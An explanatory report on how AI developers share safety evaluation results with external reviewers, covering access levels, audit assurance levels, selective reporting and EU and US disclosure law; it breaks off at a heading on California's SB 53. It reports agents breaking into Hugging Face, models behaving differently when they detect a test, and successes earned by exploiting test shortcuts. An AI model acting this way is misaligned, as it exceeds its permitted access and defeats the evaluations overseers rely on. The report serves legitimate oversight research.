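# How AI developers disclose safety evaluation results to external reviewers

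## What are safety evaluation results, and who reviews them from outside?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether a safeguard works. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests themselves. Their testers might ask a model to plan laboratory steps that would help someone make a weapon, give it a simulated computer network to attack, or assign it ordinary work and check whether it lies about how it completed the task. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. People outside the company mostly see the results in summary, after the company has interpreted them.

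Much of this work concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage process among its members. An internal team first tests whether a model crosses a threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

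Developers report evaluation results in several forms. A system card accompanies a model and summarises its evaluations and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic publishes one with confidential passages removed and has shown reviewers a fuller version. A safety case is more structured and sets out a specific claim ("this model cannot meaningfully help with biological weapons"), the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use this method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and someone else still has to check.

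### From test run to public sentence

In the August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that neither of two models "reaches our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." Safety evaluations typically end in a statement like this. Getting from a test run to such a statement takes several steps, and information can be lost at each one.

The rawest form of a result is the transcript, the full record of what the tester typed, what the model wrote back and which tools it used. Sometimes it includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before its answer. Even a transcript depends on earlier choices about which version of the model to test and at what settings. In that same update, OpenAI says it ran safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there. It ran capability assessments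 at maximum effort to find the upper bound. Both choices seem reasonable, but a reader who sees only the percentages will not know that the two sets of tests used different reasoning settings.

Scores at this stage also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A strong model tested carelessly can score as low as a weak model tested thoroughly. Some runs also go unreported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, includes a checklist that covers whether testers ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the reported version differs from the released one. Testing is harder still when models notice that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's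 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Next, a person, a script or another model scores each transcript, reducing a long record to a number. The reason for a failure is usually lost. A model that lacked the skill and a model whose software tool crashed can both score zero. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests sometimes find mistakes in how the developer ran them, biases in the scoring, or results that change a lot when the wording changes slightly.

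The volume of transcripts makes it hard to go back to them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent six days on site investigating. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives the account. A developer's own staff presumably face the same problem, but with more time and better tools.

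The evaluation team then has to interpret the score, because the test may not measure what its name suggests. High marks on questions about pathogens may reflect ordinary microbiology, and a "capture the flag" exercise, a kind of hacking puzzle, may reward puzzle-solving more than real attacking skill. Brundage and colleagues also point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. "We found nothing" is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, especially if the team did not look hard. The team knows this, but later readers will know it only if the caveat is reported with the score.

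Judging the risk requires more than interpreting a score. It also requires considering the safeguards, the likely users and what an attacker could do without the model. Competent people can disagree about this judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

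Sign-off turns the judgement into a decision about whether to deploy. Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, which it has since rewritten, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, records that before going ahead they had to share the decision, a report on the model's capabilities and any internal or outside feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust were therefore informed before deployment, but only after the decision had been made and the report written. A sign-off also doesn't naturally record degrees of doubt, so a team that is 60% confident and a team that is 95% confident may both end up with "proceed".

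The public reads the developer's conclusion in the system card, the last step in disclosure. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that cards often left out how testers had worked and sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some omissions are legitimate, since details of a biological threat could help an attacker, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that such reasons explain most of the gaps. Even full transcripts might not be enough if the conclusions themselves are hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

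### What external reviewers do

An "external reviewer" is any person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims, and the term covers quite different jobs.

Most external reviewers test models. METR measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its developers), SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular covers hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such groups early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards and sometimes with access to the chain of thought, and letting them apply their own methods. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try their own scenarios and rate how much the model would help a novice. This is separate from red teaming, in which people try to break specific safeguards.

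Testers are valuable because they produce new evidence, but they need time and access to do it. Most get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer can. Time is also short. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, compared with the 20 or more often necessary under a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted.

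Other reviewers read the developer's argument instead of running tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can spot a bad inference or an unstated assumption, but they will probably miss an error in the original test run if the developer missed it too.

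Auditing an organisation is a larger job because it covers how a company guards its models, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as checking whether specific claims are true and evaluating the company's systems and practices against a standard. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing as they fully define it did not exist, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

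An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a period, with access to staff and internal systems. Six METR employees began doing this at Anthropic in October 2026, with company hardware, desks and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. An embedded evaluator can ask about a test that does not appear in a report, if the terms allow it.

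Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed, and count their work among the few examples of deeper access. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of this work, because most struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the pace of change.

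### First, second and third party

Auditors in other industries classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the company, and people in AI have borrowed their terms with some confusion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a party that has a contract with the company, such as a customer, examines them or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines them, usually against a standard fixed in advance.

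Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* uses different categories. It classifies in-house work as first-party, contracted research as second-party, and only research without a contract with the developer as third-party, with grey areas in between.

The difference matters for nearly every tester named so far. OpenAI calls its outside testers third parties, but they sign confidentiality agreements, OpenAI offers all of them compensation (some decline), and the contract excerpts it has published require its written approval before a tester publishes. By Longpre and Appel's definition, that is second-party work. Raji and colleagues draw a separate distinction, counting oversight by anyone with a direct contract with the company as internal, and they warn that people already use "external" and "third party" interchangeably. It seems safer to ignore the label and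 ask who pays, who picks the reviewer and who can block publication. A contract does give testers access that ordinary users lack, whereas an academic with an ordinary account can publish without anyone's permission but sees only what any user can see.

### How outside review developed, 2023 to 2026

Outside groups began testing unreleased frontier models in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of that year. The practice did not become routine, and by 2024 critics were complaining that developers barely used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since those two tests, and Google DeepMind seemed to have shared a model with the UK institute only minimally. Google had also given a few outside groups some weeks to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could switch off its safety filters but could not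 see the model's internals. Some of the obstacles were practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken significant engineering support, and part of the difficulty seems to have been keeping a test model running while the company rebuilt the systems underneath it.

Outside testers gained wider access in 2025. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and said that outside assessors had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests still often came just before release, on the finished model. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, after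 that summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). METR's team started at Anthropic in October. OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, but Mother Jones judged that the terms fell well short of OpenAI's pledge.

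Three questions remain open. The first is what developers should share, and with whom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and publish reasoned conclusions. The public would then have to trust conclusions based on evidence it may never see. The second is what happens to information inside the company when a small group tests a model, judges the risk and approves it. Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink, where members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves, and about pressure to sign off early. The third is whether people who have publicly called a model safe come under pressure to defend that claim when new evidence arrives. There is little direct evidence on this from AI companies, and most of the evidence comes from older fields such as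 financial auditing and safety engineering.

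## What does a reviewer need to see to check a safety claim?

Suppose a developer reports that its model tried to break into a simulated company network and failed. A reviewer checking that claim needs to know how many times the model tried, how much help the testers gave it, what went wrong in the failed runs, and whether the developer has shown all of them.

### How much "the model failed" proves

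A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can fail a task in one run and complete it in the next with nothing changed. Call its chance of success in a single run p. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of p seriously once it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives n failures is therefore the one that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

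p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of ten runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 26%, so it might still succeed one time in four. The bound falls to 3% if it fails all of a hundred runs, and to 0.3% if it fails all of a thousand.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on who might use the model, because a low success rate may still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but someone who ran it 500 times would almost certainly get at least one success. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), recommends that reports consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

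The formula accounts only for chance. If a missing file makes the task impossible, the model will fail every time, and the 3% bound will not reflect its ability. OpenAI lists several faults of this kind, including unreliable tools, scoring rules that reject correct answers, and refusals that hide what the model could have done. A company hosting the model may also have set it up badly. Transcripts of failed runs can reveal these faults.

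The bound also covers only the task that the testers repeated. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for the score of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. That interval estimates how the model would do on other, similar questions. If testers repeat one question 100 times instead, a reviewer learns how the model handles that question but very little about how it would handle others.

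A reviewer also needs to see how testers drew out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's guidance cites a test by the UK's AISI in which a model attacked a simulated network. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound when it is still rising like this. The software around the model, called the harness, also affects scores. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available during a long task.

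Transcripts can also show that a score overstates a model's capability. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

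### When the model detects the test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, a thousand failures bound its success rate only in tests, and more runs would not bound its success rate in use.

There is some direct evidence that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary user cannot run this experiment because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

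A reviewer can search the chain of thought for remarks about testing, but models do not always write such thoughts down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, also warns testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model that never mentions being tested may still have noticed.

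Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. The researchers told the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. It still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, which checks whether a model would act against its developers' intentions.

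Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume models always know they are being tested and that this always affects black-box results. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, and Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it asks for. Its narrower proposal, which seems hard to reject, is that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

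### Access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what a developer can share into access to the model, information about it, and time to use both.

Black-box access is the shallowest kind, but a developer can still give reviewers more than customers get, such as versions of the model saved at different points in training, the raw chain of thought, a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, or a way to switch off the safety filters.

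Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some control over it. The reviewer can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. The reviewer can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. This helps when dangerous answers are rare, because the reviewer can read a low probability directly instead of running the model thousands of times until such an answer appears. Reading probabilities this way probably works best for short answers.

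White-box access lets the reviewer inspect and change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and retrain the model towards any goal. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed commercial model.

They sort information into four kinds and describe a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive version of each:

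- **Training data.** A developer might list the topics it excluded, estimate how much dual-use material got past its filters, or let reviewers search the data under controlled conditions.
- **The deployed system.** This starts with the standing instructions and tools the model receives. Fuller versions add settings that are not public and the design of the software around the model.
- **Internal evaluations.** The minimal version is a set of assertions, possibly just yes or no. METR received one from OpenAI, which attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. The substantial version adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the comprehensive version adds full reports and transcripts.
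- **Safeguards.** A developer can list them, report how often its filters make mistakes, or let reviewers test the filters directly.

Time limits how much a reviewer can check. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, reviewers can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that broke. A longer review may delay the release, and if the developer keeps changing the model, the version under review may no longer be the one it ships.

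Limited access can cause testers to miss dangers. No one can try every prompt, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thought of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If outsiders can test a model only after release, the product's filters may hide the model's full ability, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests to reach a firm conclusion. Limited access can also cause false alarms, because a tester without the time to repeat a surprising result, or the context to interpret it, may report a danger that isn't there.

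A developer can only partly make up for giving reviewers too little access, information or time by giving them more of the others. Access to word probabilities can save time because reviewers need fewer runs to get steady estimates. But Charnock and colleagues point out that some backdoors would be very hard to find without white-box access, even with the complete training data, and that a large file of documents is of little use to a reviewer who has four days to read it.

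They combine these elements into three Access Levels, which they match to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code:

- **AL1** gives black-box access, minimal information about most things, fuller detail on safeguards, and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access and a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests. It might suit a model with a large jump in ability.
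- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days. It might suit a case in which the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can already provide AL2, though they had only public information about what companies share. A reviewer at AL1 can produce new results but can do little to check the developer's. If the developer says only that the model failed, the reviewer cannot tell whether that result came from ten runs or a thousand. At AL2 the reviewer should learn the number of runs, but gets the transcripts that would explain the failures only at AL3. There is a good case for providing transcripts earlier, since a reviewer can read a sample without access to the model's internals.

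### Four levels of assurance

How convincing a review is depends partly on access, but Brundage and colleagues also consider how long the audit lasts, whether the auditors look beyond a single model, and how much they take on trust. The table lists the evidence needed at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels.

| Level | Length | Evidence the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
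|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; chain of thought; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
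| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant staff member or internal message | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

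The largest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of their own testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but does not check the developer's results. An AAL-2 auditor checks those results by repeating a sample of the developer's tests. The auditor also checks whether the company followed its own release procedure, and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to confirm that they match.

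Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They thought the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They suggested AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 at best.

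### Why a reviewer needs every result

A reviewer can find nothing wrong with a test and still be misled about the model because the developer left out other tests. The best-known measurement of how much such omissions can distort the evidence comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had on file for 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published.

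The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files positive, and journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only three appeared as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), while the FDA's files showed 38 out of 74 (51%). The doctor would have been misled even if every published trial had been well run.

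The same thing could easily happen with AI tests, which are much cheaper to repeat. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 26% of runs, a batch of ten runs has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. A developer that ran 20 such batches would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes. A reviewer who saw only that batch would see no successes in ten runs, even though the full 200 runs had probably produced around 50.

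Selective reporting can distort results without anyone being dishonest. Testers discard runs for good reasons, such as a bug in the software, but they may look harder for bugs when a result surprises them. Developers can also mislead by choosing which version of a model to report on. Charnock and colleagues warn about companies that publish only the results with safeguards switched on, because the model may prove more dangerous once someone gets around them. An outside tester who publishes only the most alarming transcript overstates the danger.

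Turner and colleagues could make their comparison because a regulator held a full list of the trials and the original plan for each. A reviewer of an AI model usually has no such list, so the developer has to supply one. The International Network advises testers to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to record the settings they tried and dropped. It also considers it best practice to preregister, which means deciding on the experiments and drafting the report before testing starts. *PREP-Eval v1.0* gives a step-by-step protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. With a plan and a complete log, a reviewer can look for tests that the developer planned but never reported. A developer could still run tests informally first and register only those it expected to pass, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see logs and computing records.

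### Standards for reporting tests

Several groups have tried to specify what an evaluation report should contain. They agree on the basics and leave out different things.

OpenAI wants evaluators to start from the claim they are testing. For a claim about the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as strongly as the relevant adversary could. The report should then describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation, and the checks for problems such as cheating or deliberate underperformance, all within the limits of security and confidentiality. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

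The International Network is stricter about statistics and record-keeping. It tells testers to run several trials of each question, report the uncertainty, and keep full logs. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only from questions they didn't look at during tuning. The guidance covers automated capability tests. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, a model's tendencies, or agents that carry out long tasks, though these tests produce many of the most worrying results.

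Canada's innovation department (ISED) wants confidence intervals in almost every report and a statement of the evaluator's ties to the developer, neither of which is on OpenAI's list. ISED also suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which may need to know exactly how an attack worked to fix the weakness. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports identify the auditor and explain the scope, methods, resources available to the auditor, safeguards on the process, and how others reviewed the work.

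In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It gives developers a template for describing what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. Charnock and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers can describe these tests in more depth without publishing dangerous details. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions of a review. Its recommendations include giving evaluators a model's standing instructions, information about its training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) records that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

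Evals-Consensus, a project to find common ground among evaluators, issued its first guidance in mid-2026. It used a public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes recommendations on how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The literature review in *Evaluation Cards* fed into a Delphi study that was probably the same one. Expert agreement can establish a shared minimum for reports, but it is weak evidence that meeting the minimum will help catch more errors.

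A good public report also cannot replace access to evidence. In August 2026 NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described a working group that will examine published biological evaluations. The group will study whether the tasks measure what they should and whether scores stay stable across runs and raters, but it will not request unpublished evaluation data. It may therefore find flaws in a test's design, but it will have no way to detect mistakes in how a developer ran the test. A reviewer would need full transcripts to check for such mistakes, and neither OpenAI's list nor the International Network's guidance requires anyone to hand them over.

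### Why developers withhold evidence

Developers have reason to be cautious, because deeper access carries greater risks. Researchers have shown that someone who can see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. With white-box access, an attacker might recover some of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief who obtained all of them would have the developer's product and could run it without any safeguards.

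Misuse is a separate worry, because a helpful-only model would help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack as readily as it would help an honest one run a test. Notes on bypassing a filter are useful to attackers, and transcripts of biological tests may name particular pathogens or methods. ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold this material from the public, but suggests that they describe how they built and validated a dangerous test set, perhaps with harmless examples.

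Competition is also a concern. Evaluators often work for several developers and could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Details of how a company selects its training data would be valuable to a rival. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be busy with a release.

Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage among the risks, because a model's worrying behaviour might become public. This risk deserves less weight than the others. If developers could withhold evidence for this reason, they could hide the worrying behaviour that the review is meant to find.

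Reviews in older industries already use workable protections against most of the other risks. A developer can let reviewers use a model through an interface that keeps its parameters on the developer's servers. It can give them accounts that expire automatically and show only what each person needs, and log every file they open. It can keep sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty, though they may limit what a reviewer can publish.

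Developers have already shared some of this material. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for other weaknesses. That suggests the security objection to AL2 can be met, at least for government bodies. A small nonprofit with weaker computer security may present a greater risk, and a developer could reasonably ask it to work on site.

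### Protecting the evaluator's secrets

Evaluators also need to keep some information confidential. If a developer obtains a test, the questions may end up in its next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and a high score will then show only that the model was trained on the answers. ISED therefore advises evaluators to keep a large proportion of each test set private. Withholding only half the questions would not be enough, because a developer could use the published half to generate thousands of similar ones.

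This creates a problem when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer could record the evaluator's questions, or recognise the evaluator's account and treat it differently. Moving the model to the evaluator's computers would protect the questions but expose the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both parties "mutual privacy" and argue that external evaluation cannot work well without it.

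One proposed solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads an encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The test runs inside the enclave, which releases only the results both sides agreed to share. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program ran, so each side can verify this without trusting the other.

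Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint that commits it to one model. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the results came from that model. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, and the developer can't secretly substitute a safer model. In its basic form, this method doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret, because the developer needs them to run the test.

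Both methods are hard to use at the scale of frontier models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can widely rely on them. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time. The methods also protect only what goes into them. An enclave can prove that a model scored zero on a set of questions, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find out why.

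## What does the law require developers to disclose, and to whom?

No AI law in Europe or the United States requires developers to publish transcripts of their safety tests. As of early December 2026, the only outsider clearly entitled to the evaluation results themselves is a regulator, under the European rules. The public gets summaries. Illinois will require outside auditors from 2028, and they should be able to see results too, though the statute is somewhat ambiguous on this point.

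| Instrument | What the public gets | What the government gets | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, in some cases | The full model report, with evaluation results and sample outputs | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions; the AI Office can also test | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
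| California SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of assessments of internal use; incident reports | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | The redacted audit report; summaries of assessments of internal use; incident reports | Annual audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
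| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

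Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show their compliance in other ways.

A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one first. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the risk is acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. It also covers how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at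 least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

If a broken tool spoiled one run in ten, five random transcripts would miss the fault 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should. Random selection at least stops an honest developer from sending only its tidiest runs. None of the American state laws requires anything comparable.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip independent testing if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already well understood. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This second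 exception could apply often, because a developer that wants very strict security may find that few evaluators qualify. The European Commission has invited experts to help it develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, which should make the exception harder to abuse.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken their safeguards.

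The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as the powers to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The Office began requesting documentation that month. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late if Borak's report is right.

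OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Some of the requests concerned copyright and training data, while others covered model security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission also asked what access developers give to external evaluators, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, which relays a report by Euractiv. Charnock and colleagues had only public information on that question, so the answers could be valuable if the Commission publishes them.

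These requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access that includes source code, which is far more than most outside testers get today. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that would require developers to provide access in a "timely and effective manner". The rules would also require the Commission to consider an expert's shared ownership, staff and contracts when judging their independence.

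Regulators can also learn of problems before the public does. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the July 2026 hacking incidents before going public. That was shortly before the new powers took effect.

### California's SB 53

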